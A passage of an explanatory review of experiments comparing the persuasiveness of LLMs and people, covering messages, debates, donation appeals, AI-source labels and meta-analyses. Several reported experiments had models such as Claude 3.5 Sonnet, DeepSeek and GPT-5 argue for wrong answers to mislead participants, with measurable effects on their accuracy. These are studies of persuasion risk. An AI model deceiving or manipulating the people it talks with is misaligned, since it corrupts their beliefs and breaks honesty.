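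This would explain why GPT-3 could already persuade about as well as people in 2022. But the finding is limited to models from 2024 and to messages that can't respond to the reader. In conversation, AI has since been more persuasive than expert humans, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

### Political consultants

Some campaigns can afford professional writers, who are a harder test for an LLM than lay writers. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, therefore recruited eight American political consultants to write 18 messages of under 200 words. The messages argued for and against three statements: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration. GPT-4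 wrote messages on the same positions, with a target length of 187 words, the consultants' average.

The 4,955 readers were split almost evenly between Democrats and Republicans. Everyone outside a control group read one message on each issue and then rated their support. GPT-4 beat the consultants by 3.0 points on a 100-point scale when arguing for the statements and by 2.4 when arguing against them. The results look different when broken down by position.

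| Position argued | Political side | GPT-4's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine mandates are not a good response | Right | 6.27 |
| Elections are rigged | Right | 4.14 |
| Deportations are a good solution | Right | 3.39 |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response | Left | 1.49 (not significant) |
| Elections are not rigged | Left | 0.86 (not significant) |
| Deportations are not a good solution | Left | −0.07 (not significant) |

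GPT-4's lead over the consultants averages 4.6 points on the right-wing positions and 0.8 on the left-wing ones. All the consultants were Democrats, because the researchers had trouble recruiting conservatives, so they were arguing against their own side on half of the positions.

Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether the consultants had put less effort into those messages and found them about as long as the others. But length is a weak test of effort, and a weaker one of conviction. A Democrat can dutifully write 187 words on rigged elections without finding the argument that would persuade an undecided reader. The left-wing positions therefore give the fairer comparison, and on those GPT-4 and the consultants did about equally well. Bai and colleagues avoided this problem by using only writers who supported the policy.

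Even that result rests on very few messages. For each position, readers saw one of three messages by consultants or one of three by GPT-4. With thousands of readers, the experiment can measure the effects of those messages fairly precisely, but three other consultants might have written better or worse ones. The task was also unusual for professionals, who often work in teams, may spend weeks on a campaign's messages, and are more used to writing slogans and speeches than arguments of 8 to 12 sentences.

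When GPT-4 was told to write as a partisan Democrat or Republican for readers of the same party, its messages were not significantly more persuasive, on average, than the plain version. The researchers had expected them to be.

Wine Access, an online wine retailer, ran a randomised trial with the daily promotional emails it sent customers. In one experiment, people wrote some of the emails and an LLM trained on the company's most successful emails of the past five years wrote the others. The University of Chicago's business school reports that the two performed similarly, but the LLM's emails cost far less to produce. The trial's outcome is closer to real behaviour than the survey responses in the political studies. However, the LLM learned from emails that people had written, so its success doesn't show that an LLM could have done the job without those writers.

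### GPT-3 and the US health agency

An early comparison, *Working with AI to persuade* (Karinshak, Liu and colleagues, 2023), found GPT-3's messages in favour of COVID-19 vaccination clearly more persuasive than professional ones from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The 852 participants each read one message without being told its source. Those who read a GPT-3 message rated it as more effective and its arguments as stronger than those who read a CDC message did, and they had more positive attitudes to vaccination afterwards.

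The first two of those results concern only perceived persuasiveness. The third comes closer to measuring attitude change. The researchers didn't measure attitudes beforehand, but they assigned the messages at random, so a difference between the groups should reflect either the messages or chance.

Among unvaccinated participants, that difference was 0.89 points on a nine-point scale, or about 0.35 standard deviations. That is more than three times Tappin and Hewitt's estimate of the effect of an average health message compared with *no* message. Such a large difference between two short messages on the same subject is hard to believe, and chance differences between the groups probably inflated it. The researchers found a smaller gap in the same direction when they repeated the comparison on new participants, but they used the same messages, so the repeat can't show whether other GPT-3 messages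 would do as well.

Karinshak and colleagues compared GPT-3's best messages with ordinary messages from the CDC. They first generated 92 messages with GPT-3 and checked whether each was accurate, relevant and at least an attempt to persuade. Only 22 passed without edits. Some of the failures were about the wrong disease, and GPT-3 often got facts about COVID-19 vaccines wrong because its training data ended before the pandemic. From the messages that passed, they chose ten that they considered GPT-3's best work. The ten CDC messages came from the agency's social media posts and communication toolkit, and the researchers saw no need to pick the strongest.

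### Donation appeals in 2026

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), the newest comparison, measured donations. Americans saw six short Twitter-style posts, each asking for donations to a different cancer research charity. They had a 10-cent bonus, which they could keep or divide among the charities. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025, wrote half of the posts, and people wrote the rest.

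The study compared the same set of GPT-4.5 posts with posts by two groups of people. In the first experiment, with 658 participants, the human writers were 16 students and graduates with training in behavioural science. In the second, with 642 participants, they were 164 members of the public, and the ten whose posts were most successful each won $10.

| | Against trained writers | Against lay writers with a bonus |
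|---|---|---|
| Share of the bonus given to an LLM post | 14.2% | 13.3% |
| Share given to a human post | 12.7% | 10.5% |
| Rated persuasiveness of LLM posts (1 to 7) | 5.09 | 4.81 |
| Rated persuasiveness of human posts (1 to 7) | 4.84 | 4.46 |

All four differences between GPT-4.5 and people are statistically significant, but the amounts of money are tiny. An LLM post raised about 0.15 cents (12%) more than one by a trained writer and 0.28 cents (27%) more than one by a lay writer. If training helps people write appeals, we would expect the larger lead over lay writers, but chance could easily explain the difference between the two leads.

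Participants saw all six posts on one page, and the donations came from a fixed pot, so more money for one charity meant less for the others. The experiment shows that GPT-4.5's posts won a larger share when they competed directly with human posts, but not that they made people more generous. If every charity used an LLM, the advantage might disappear. To test whether LLM posts increase giving, researchers would have to show some participants only LLM posts and others only human posts, and compare total donations.

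GPT-4.5 led on both persuasiveness ratings and donations, but the ratings alone would have exaggerated its lead. In standard deviations of the individual scores, the gap was about 0.16 for ratings and 0.08 for donations in the first experiment, and 0.21 and 0.13 in the second.

A third of the posts were deliberately aimed at the wrong audience, so that a young, left-wing, non-religious woman might see a post meant for an older, right-wing, religious man. This lowered the ratings of GPT-4.5's posts but barely affected those of the human posts, perhaps because the human writers had tailored theirs less noticeably. In the second experiment, GPT-4.5 led by 0.54 points on posts for a general audience, but by only 0.11 on the mismatched ones. A charity that knew its audience, or didn't tailor its posts, could expect a lead closer to 0.54. The mismatch did not clearly affect donations more for one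 kind of post than for the other.

GPT-4.5's posts did better despite being harder to read. They had longer words and a more varied vocabulary, and they scored more than a standard deviation higher on a formula that estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs. They were also more positive in tone and used more moral language. Caffier and colleagues didn't vary these differences one at a time, so any or none of them might have helped. The result does suggest that a 280-character appeal can be good without simple wording. It also fits the alcohol study by Jongenelis and colleagues, in which ratings of how easy a message was to understand didn't help predict behaviour.

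The writers in this study were not professional fundraisers, and GPT-4.5 was no longer a leading model by 2026. A comparison between a current model and experienced fundraising copywriters could favor either.

### Picking the best messages

Karinshak and colleagues picked ten good messages, and Bai and colleagues' experiments give a direct estimate of how much picking can improve a result. When people picked one of five LLM messages, the picked messages moved readers by 0.94 points more than unpicked ones, averaged over both experiments (95% interval −0.01 to 1.88). That would be a large improvement, since the messages moved readers by only two to four points, but the interval just includes zero.

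In theory, the gain depends on how much the messages differ and how well the picker can tell. If the true effects of the messages follow a bell curve, picking one of five improves the expected effect by

gain = 1.16 × *r* × *s*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the messages' true effects, *r* is the correlation between the picker's judgments and those effects, and 1.16 is how far the best of five random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations.

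Tappin and Hewitt's estimates for health messages suggest an *s* of about 0.02. A perfect picker would then gain 0.023, about a quarter of the average effect of 0.1. With an *r* of 0.2, the gain would be less than 0.005, too small for an ordinary experiment to detect. The campaign professionals in Broockman and colleagues' study, who did barely better than chance, would gain little more than that.

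Choosing among messages matters much more when some are useless. Anyone can reject a vaccine message about the wrong disease, and three-quarters of the GPT-3 messages needed edits or were unusable. Modern models rarely fail so badly, so human review probably adds less persuasive power now than it did in 2022, although it can still catch false claims.

A fair comparison also has to select the LLM and human messages in the same way. In Bai and colleagues' smoking experiment, LLM messages picked as the best of five did 1.68 points better than human messages, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. The human messages were not selected this way, and doing so might have eliminated the difference.

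### Length and topic

LLM messages are often longer than the human messages they are compared with, which leaves room for more arguments. In Bai and colleagues' two comparisons, the LLM messages averaged 237 words and the human messages 200. The human messages were about as persuasive, even though they were at a disadvantage if length helps.

Across the studies, though, the more successful messages weren't consistently longer. GPT-4 came out ahead of the consultants with messages of about the same length. GPT-3's vaccine messages got better ratings than the CDC's despite being shorter, at 49 words on average against 65. GPT-4.5's donation posts (36 words) did better than both the slightly longer posts by trained writers (39 words) and the shorter ones by lay writers (30 words). None of these experiments varied length on its own, so it may still have contributed to individual results.

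How far people's views shift depends heavily on the topic, whoever wrote the message. LLM messages had twice the effect on views about a smoking ban as on those about assault weapons, where opinions are more entrenched. Shifts can be larger still on topics that few people have thought about, which makes a difference between writers easier to detect. The topic can also favour one writer over another, as it did when Democratic consultants had to argue for deportations.

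### Telling readers that an AI wrote the message

In all these comparisons, readers didn't know which messages came from an LLM. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act require labels on some AI-generated content. If labels made readers harder to persuade, these results would overstate how persuasive LLM messages are in practice.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested this on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. They took four little-discussed proposals from Anthropic's collection, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and had GPT-4o write one message in favour of each. Everyone assigned to a proposal read the same message, but a third were told that an expert AI model had written it, a third that a human policy expert had, and a third were told nothing about who wrote it. Participants rated their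 support from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

Support rose by 9.74 points on average. It rose by 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% interval from 2.89 less to 0.80 more). The results with the AI label and with no label differed by only 0.11 points. This comparison is more relevant to policy, since most proposed laws would label AI messages but not human ones. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or how willing they were to share it.

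This is a good experiment because the text was the same under every label and nearly 95% of participants who saw the AI label believed it. It can't rule out a small penalty for the AI label, because the interval for the comparison with a human expert includes effects of two or three points. Older participants reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one, but age was one of five characteristics that Gallegos and colleagues tested, so that result needs to be replicated.

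The wording of the label may also matter, since "expert AI model" sounds more impressive than a plain notice that a text is AI-generated. GPT-4o's messages also relied on evidence and expert endorsements, which readers may accept from a machine more readily than a moving personal story.

Earlier studies found that source labels did have a negative effect, but those studies mostly measured ratings. Karinshak and colleagues repeated their vaccine experiment with 1,496 people and varied the stated source of the messages. The table shows the average rating of argument strength on a scale from 1 to 5.

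| Stated source | GPT-3 messages | CDC messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 | 3.60 |
| AI | 3.60 | 3.63 |
| Doctor | 3.79 | 3.70 |
| CDC | 3.81 | 3.82 |

The AI label removed GPT-3's advantage. Karinshak and colleagues attribute this to a lack of trust in AI, and their participants did trust AI less than doctors or the CDC. But distrust alone should also have lowered the ratings of CDC messages with an AI label, and it didn't. The labels also had no clear effect on attitudes to vaccination.

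Lim and Schmälzle (2023), in *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages*, found a weaker version of the same pattern. They asked 142 young adults to rate messages against vaping, half written by Bloom, an early open model, and half taken from Twitter. On a five-point scale, the AI messages scored 0.13 points higher without source labels, but only 0.02 points higher with accurate ones. Noels and colleagues describe further studies with mixed results, including one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when told that an AI had written them.

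A label can therefore lower people's opinion of a message without much changing its effect on them, which would be another case where perceived and actual persuasiveness differ. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gallegos and colleagues also found that labels didn't lower judgments of accuracy. Labels may even help in some situations. Stanford (2025) describes research by Tormala and Lu in which people were more receptive to opposing messages that they believed came from AI.

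Readers also no longer assume that a person wrote an unlabelled text, and a label adds less information the more they already suspect AI. In late 2022, only about 5% of Bai and colleagues' participants thought an AI had written what they read. A year later, 25% of those who read only the political consultants' messages thought so. By mid-2024, 31% of Gallegos and colleagues' participants suspected AI when they saw no label.

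Many readers may not notice a label saying that AI wrote a text. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German experiment on nutrition advice in which such a label made little difference to people's ratings. Only about 42% of those shown the label reported that the text mentioned a source.

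## Do LLMs persuade better than people in conversation?

Someone writing a leaflet about giving blood has to guess what puts readers off. In a conversation, a potential donor can say that they fainted last time, and the persuader can respond to that. The persuader can also ask about the donor's life and choose arguments to suit them. If the two talk repeatedly, the donor finds out whether the persuader's claims hold up, which can make later attempts easier or harder.

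Single messages by LLMs are about as persuasive as those by ordinary people, but in text conversations the newest models have been clearly more persuasive than people, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers. Averages of earlier experiments don't show this lead, largely because of which experiments they include.

One experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tested whether an LLM could change correct answers that students had confidently given to a reasoning question. Students changed their answer 42% of the time when the LLM argued for the wrong answer in conversation, and 17% of the time when they saw only a note from the LLM stating the wrong answer. The note gave no reasons, so the gap reflects the effect of the LLM's arguments as well as the effect of conversation.

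### Paid persuaders in a quiz

For *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people online. (Some researchers cite the paper under Philipp Schoenegger, another of its lead authors.) Of these, 888 took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question, earning money for correct answers. For 354 quiz takers, another participant joined the chat and earned money whenever the quiz taker chose an assigned answer. Another 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and the remaining 180 worked alone. The answer assigned to the persuader was correct about half the time, so the experiment tested both honest persuasion and deception.

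| | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Followed Claude | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| Followed a person | 85.1% | 35.4% |
| Answered correctly with Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Answered correctly with a person | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Overall, quiz takers chose Claude's answer 67.5% of the time and a human persuader's 59.9% of the time. People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right, so without persuasion, quiz takers would have chosen the persuader's answer about 70% of the time when it was right and 30% when it was wrong, or 50% overall. Compared with that baseline, Claude gained about 18 points and the human persuaders about 10. Claude's deception cut accuracy by 15.1 points, compared with 7.8 for deception by people.

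The rate of following a truthful persuader should equal the rate of correct answers, but the two differ by six or seven points, possibly because the two measures count unanswered questions differently. The comparison between Claude and people is therefore more reliable than any single figure in the table.

A follow-up experiment with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, found a smaller advantage over people. The follow-up had no human persuaders, so Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek with the people from the first experiment, using only the types of question the two experiments shared. Quiz takers followed DeepSeek 62.6% of the time and people 59.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. DeepSeek was clearly ahead only when it argued for wrong answers (34.7% against 28.2%). This comparison is weaker than the one for Claude because the two groups of quiz takers came from different experiments.

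The human persuaders had a reason to try but no particular skill at persuasion. They wrote about 14 words per question on average, while Claude wrote 70.

### Did Claude win by writing more?

Liu and colleagues used a mediation analysis to look for the source of Claude's advantage. For each feature of the messages, this multiplies an estimate of how much more of it Claude's messages contained by an estimate of how much compliance rose with it. They examined word count, emotional tone, and the frequency of hedges ("maybe"), boosters ("deeply") and maximizers ("completely"). The table shows the estimated contribution of two of these features to Claude's advantage, in points, with 95% intervals.

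| Feature | Analysed alone | Analysed with the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Word count | 6.5 (−0.02 to 12.2) | 4.8 (−1.4 to 10.9) |
| Maximizers | 1.5 (0.8 to 2.8) | 1.4 (0.7 to 2.7) |

Word count was significant by one test when analysed alone (p = .037), but not in the joint model (p = .123). The paper takes this to mean that length isn't enough by itself and gives more weight to Claude's confident wording. However, the estimate for word count was only a quarter smaller in the joint model, and still more than three times the estimate for maximizers.

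Word count lost significance because the estimate was imprecise from the start. Claude wrote far more than almost any human persuader. Judging by the reported figures, whether the persuader was Claude or a person accounts for nearly four-fifths of the variation in word count. The effect of length can be separated from everything else about Claude only by using the differences in length among Claude's own chats and among people's, which are much smaller. Adding four more features then shrank the estimate enough to make a borderline result nonsignificant.

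Maximizers don't seem to be a general explanation either. DeepSeek used them more often than Claude but was less persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI persuaders used fewer maximizers than people did but were more persuasive. Neither study randomized the wording, so persuaders may also have chosen their words in response to how the conversation was going.

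### Learning that an adviser is wrong

Claude's lead in the quiz started at about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point per question, to about four points on the tenth. DeepSeek's lead started at about seven points and disappeared by the end. The human persuaders did as well on later questions as on earlier ones.

Most of the LLMs' decline came from questions on which they argued for the wrong answer. After a quiz taker had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference (60.0% and 59.1%). People seem to have trusted Claude less once they noticed it was wrong.

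To notice that an adviser is wrong, though, you have to know the right answer or learn it in time. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, from November 2026, tested how much this matters. Students answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, introduced only as "an advisor". In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. Students learned the right answer after each conversation in one experiment but not in another. The table shows how often the model won the fifth argument.

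| The model's record in the first four conversations | Students told the right answers | Students not told |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, a model that had been wrong on all four previous questions was as persuasive as one that had been right on all four. Even with feedback, the model that had been wrong persuaded students 61% of the time. These rates are high partly because, for each student, the researchers chose a fifth question that the student had been unsure about. They estimate that about 40% of students would have switched by chance.

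A third experiment assigned feedback at random and made the fifth argument much harder to win. This time the students had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, it persuaded them 67% of the time after a perfect record and 21% of the time after a record of only errors. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

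Students who received no feedback still often resisted the model's false claims. During the first four conversations of that experiment, the model changed their minds 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But after resisting a false claim, they didn't trust the model less the next time. A person who asks a chatbot about history or a family quarrel may never learn the right answer, so they could keep trusting it through a long run of bad advice.

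The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. All participants received feedback, and nobody told them whether their adviser was GPT-5 or a person. Over all five conversations, they ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with people 65% of the time. In first conversations where adviser and participant disagreed, the figures were 83% and 50%. A good record helped GPT-5 a lot. It won the final argument 90% of the time after being right every time, and 55% after being right half the time. For people, the figures were 51% and 45%, so a perfect record brought them little or no benefit.

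One reason may be that human advisers couldn't always explain why a right answer was right. They were ordinary participants, and about half the time they were assigned a position that contradicted their own earlier answer. When they argued for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. This makes them easier to beat than the paid persuaders in the quiz, who could expect to earn more by winning.

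### Does knowing about the other person help?

An LLM can use personal information to tailor its arguments. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this in short debates with 900 people. Each participant debated either a person or GPT-4, and some opponents of each kind received sociodemographic details about the participant. Topics varied in how strongly people tend to hold opinions on them.

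GPT-4 with personal details was more persuasive than a human opponent without them. The paper gives the result in two ways, as an 81.2% increase in the odds of higher agreement after the debate, and as GPT-4 being more persuasive 64.4% of the time. These are the same finding. If the odds for a person are 1 to 1, an 81.2% increase makes them 1.812 to 1, and

1.812 / (1.812 + 1) = 0.644

The 64.4% leaves out cases where GPT-4 and the person were equally persuasive, so it doesn't mean that GPT-4 changed 64.4% of people's minds. The 95% interval for the increase in odds is 26% to 161%, which is equivalent to GPT-4 being more persuasive between 56% and 72% of the time.

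It is less clear that the personal details made GPT-4 more persuasive. The original paper reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the details than without them (p = 0.04). In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) replaced that result because of a calculation error. The corrected increase in odds is 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6% (p = 0.07).

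The two estimates imply that GPT-4 without personal details had odds about 22% higher than a person's (1.812 / 1.487 = 1.22), equivalent to winning about 55% of the time. The best guess is still that the details helped a good deal, but the experiment was too small to tell a large benefit from none. It spread 900 people over twelve conditions, or about 75 in each. People who cite it as proof that personalised AI is more persuasive should also cite the correction.

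### Chatbots and campaign adverts

A political campaign choosing how to spend its money may care more about whether a chatbot beats an advert than whether it beats a person in a debate. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments on this with 19,145 people and seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

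The first experiment, in August 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. Some participants chatted with a model that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. Others watched a 30- to 60-second video of a person making the case, and a control group watched something unrelated. The chatbots raised the share of people who supported the policy by 20.3 percentage points on average, and the video raised it by 13.5. Claude had the largest effect (22.4 points) and Grok the smallest (18.8).

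The experiment was also meant to include a video against raising the minimum wage, but because of a technical fault, viewers saw a blank page. Chen and colleagues substituted a result from their earlier study, in which such an advert had moved opinion by 9.7 points. They adjusted this figure for differences between the two samples, which reduced it to 5.9, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. The adjustment roughly doubled the chatbots' lead, from 3.9 points to 7.7.

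The second experiment, in November 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4 again. Each model argued against the participant's existing view on one of the same two issues.

| Model | Increase in the share taking the model's side, in points |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 |

No participants in this experiment saw an advert, so three of the seven models were never compared directly with one, and the other four were compared directly only on immigration. The figures also aren't comparable with average changes on a 100-point scale, because they count people who became supporters. Someone who was already close to supporting needed only a small change of opinion to be counted.

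The chatbots also had much more time to make their case. A typical conversation in the first experiment contained 614 words from the chatbot, while a speaker gets through perhaps 75 to 150 words in a video of that length. A campaign can use the result to compare how each format affects someone who sits through it, but the result doesn't show that an LLM argues better than the person in the video. Far more voters will also see an advert than will agree to a long political chat.

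### Debaters and canvassers

The strongest evidence that LLMs can persuade better than skilled people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, published in June 2026 and revised in November. It covers four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a persuader, and a control group chatted with an LLM about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

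| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers tried hard to help the people win. The tournament had started with 1,154 competitors. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose which proposals to argue about, were paid for around eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000.

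For the coaching, 43 debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed which of their conversations had worked and what the AI would have said in their place. They then wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. (The last row of the table uses the AI's results from the coaching experiment. Measured against the AI in their own first experiment, the debaters had trailed by 6.0 points.)

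No individual human persuader was reliably better than the AI, and the AI's advantage held on all ten proposals. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

The AI lost its advantage when the researchers made it write replies of about the same length and speed as the coached debaters'. The difference between them was then 0.0 points (with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Before this restriction, the AI had written 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters had written 54 words in about 95 seconds. The AI's lead therefore seems to come from how much it can say, which the researchers trace to its information density.

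The setting did favour the AI in some respects. Canvassers usually talk to people aloud, but here they had to type. The researchers also blocked copying and pasting to stop anyone using AI-written text, so the human persuaders couldn't paste in arguments they had prepared. All the persuaders were strangers to the participants, and a friend or family doctor might do better than any of them.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a company that had raised funds for the charity Save the Children for seven years, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. Save the Children wasn't competing with other causes for the money, as the cancer charities were in Caffier and colleagues' experiment, so these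 conversations did make people more generous.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the proposals again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead therefore shrank from over five points to 1.5. When the researchers offered participants in the donation experiment a new bonus after about four and a half months, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave. A single conversation therefore probably matters less in practice than the immediate results suggest.

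### Averaging across experiments

Researchers have twice pooled the evidence on whether AI is more persuasive than people, and both times found no overall difference. *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023) combined 121 experiments with a total of 53,977 participants. These included studies of virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors, so the paper is weak evidence about modern chatbots. According to the summary in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* (Chang, Cai and Zhao, 2025), AI was worse than people at changing participants' intentions. It influenced behaviour more than people did in one-way communication, such as newscasts, but not in live chats. The newest experiments would suggest the opposite pattern.

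Hölbling and colleagues included only studies of LLMs. They found an average difference near zero (g = 0.02, 95% interval −0.048 to 0.093), based on twelve estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. If the twelve estimates are a fair sample, the true average lies between a very small lead for people and a small one for LLMs. An earlier version, *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, covered eight studies and reported a g of 0.01.

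An average near zero doesn't mean that LLMs and people were equally persuasive in each study. The statistic I² estimates how much of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies:

I² = variance of the true effects / (variance of the true effects + variance from sampling error)

Here it was 76%, so chance explains only about a quarter of the variation. If we weight the twelve estimates equally, the reported figures imply that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.11, so most would lie between about −0.2 and 0.2. Differences of that size matter, because Tappin and Hewitt put the entire effect of an average health message at 0.1. LLMs were probably more persuasive than people in some settings and less persuasive in others.

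The average also combines very different comparisons. Seven of the twelve estimates come from single messages and five from conversations. Nearly half of the participants (8,411) come from the earlier study by Chen and colleagues' team. That study compared an older Claude model with campaign adverts, not with people in conversation, and the model did about as well as the adverts.

The studies also measure different outcomes, from ratings of a message to answers in a quiz. O'Keefe found that messages that change attitudes more generally change behaviour more too, but this may not hold for AI conversations. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type. The combinations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most, and the effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated.

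Even for a single outcome, g depends on how it is calculated. In the quiz, each person's compliance rate had a standard deviation of about 20 points, so Claude's lead of 7.6 points gives a g of about 0.38. If we instead treat every answer as a separate yes or no and use a standard conversion from odds ratios, g is about 0.18. Hölbling and colleagues list the quiz outcome as a "binary proportion", which suggests they used the second approach.

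They also tried to explain the variation between studies with three characteristics: LLM family, topic, and whether people read a message or had a conversation. None was significant on its own. A statistical model with all three explained 82% of the variation and suggested that LLMs do much better in conversation. This is weak evidence for the newer experiments' findings, despite the high percentage.

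The combined model has six coefficients, and the twelve estimates come from only seven studies. Each study has its own combination of LLM family, topic and format, so the model is fitting six coefficients to seven study averages and could come close to almost any set of results. This makes it unreliable for explaining why the studies differ, though it can show that they do.

Its coefficients are also hard to believe. The estimated disadvantage of single messages is 0.05 when format is analysed alone and 0.49 in the combined model. The model also implies that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4. For a conversation with Claude on a topic outside politics and health, it predicts

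g = 0.442 − 0.271 − 0.236 = −0.065

Only the quiz study fits that description, and in it Claude was clearly more persuasive than people. The model predicts the wrong direction for one of the seven studies used to build it. Hölbling and colleagues warn that the model may be overfitted.

Their search for studies ended on 22 May 2025, and the newest LLM they included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. No later meta-analysis seems to have replaced theirs, so no pooled estimate yet includes the debaters, the canvassers or the newer models that Chen and colleagues tested. Adding those results would probably raise the overall average, but that average would still depend on how many single-message studies it included. It would be more useful to pool conversation studies separately and group them by type of human persuader, because AI's lead over ordinary members of the public was almost twice its lead over elite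 debaters.

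## How does persuasive writing by LLMs differ from persuasive writing by people?

Here are two short appeals to give blood regularly, both constructed as illustrations. One imitates the way people tend to write:

> My brother came off his motorbike in March and needed six units of blood before midnight. Strangers had donated it weeks earlier. I'd always meant to give blood too, but never had. What are you waiting for?

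The other imitates the way LLMs tend to write:

> It is understandable to feel hesitant about donating blood. However, regular donations ensure that hospitals are prepared for surgeries, accidents and emergencies. By donating regularly, you can protect vulnerable patients and strengthen your community.

The human-style appeal is based on one accident, draws on the writer's own experience and ends with a rhetorical question. The LLM-style appeal begins by acknowledging the reader's feelings, makes general claims, lists three examples and ends with a recommendation. Both passages are exaggerated. The differences researchers have measured are averages, and many people write in the LLM style.

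*Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 75 argumentative essays by recent LLMs, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 150 human essays written before ChatGPT, half of them by experts. The LLMs used three-part lists at nearly twice the experts' rate and rhetorical questions at less than half the rate people did. They also used about twice as many phrases that sound hesitant without pointing to any particular doubt, but much of that difference may be because their prompt told them to engage with uncertainty, an instruction the human writers didn't have.

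### Reading level and moral language

*Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farré, 2024) reanalysed the arguments from Anthropic's 2024 experiment, in which Claude 3 Opus was about as persuasive as people.

| Average per argument | Claude 3 Opus | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reading level (US school grade) | 13.3 | 12.2 |
| Variety of vocabulary (perplexity) | 111.4 | 102.7 |
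| Moral words | 12.1 | 9.9 |
| Sentiment (positive minus negative words) | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The reading level comes from the Flesch-Kincaid formula:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

The 1.1-grade difference between Claude's writing and people's is small, and one extra syllable in every eleven words would produce it. The two constructed passages, at grades 5.5 and 14.5, are nine grades apart. But in other experiments, GPT-4.5's donation posts were also harder to read than people's, and Liu and colleagues found that LLMs' quiz messages had more complex sentences and harder vocabulary.

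Perplexity here is the number of different words that would match a text's variety if all were used equally often. Longer texts tend to have higher perplexity and more moral words. Carrasco-Farré's measures don't adjust for length, so both gaps could come partly from Claude writing longer arguments.

Claude's and people's arguments had similar sentiment scores, but they may not have been equally emotional. The score adds points for positive words and subtracts them for negative ones, so a furious but hopeful argument can score the same as a bland one. Claude used more positive moral words, such as those about care and fairness (8.7 against people's 7.3), and more negative ones, such as those about harm and cheating (3.4 against 2.6).

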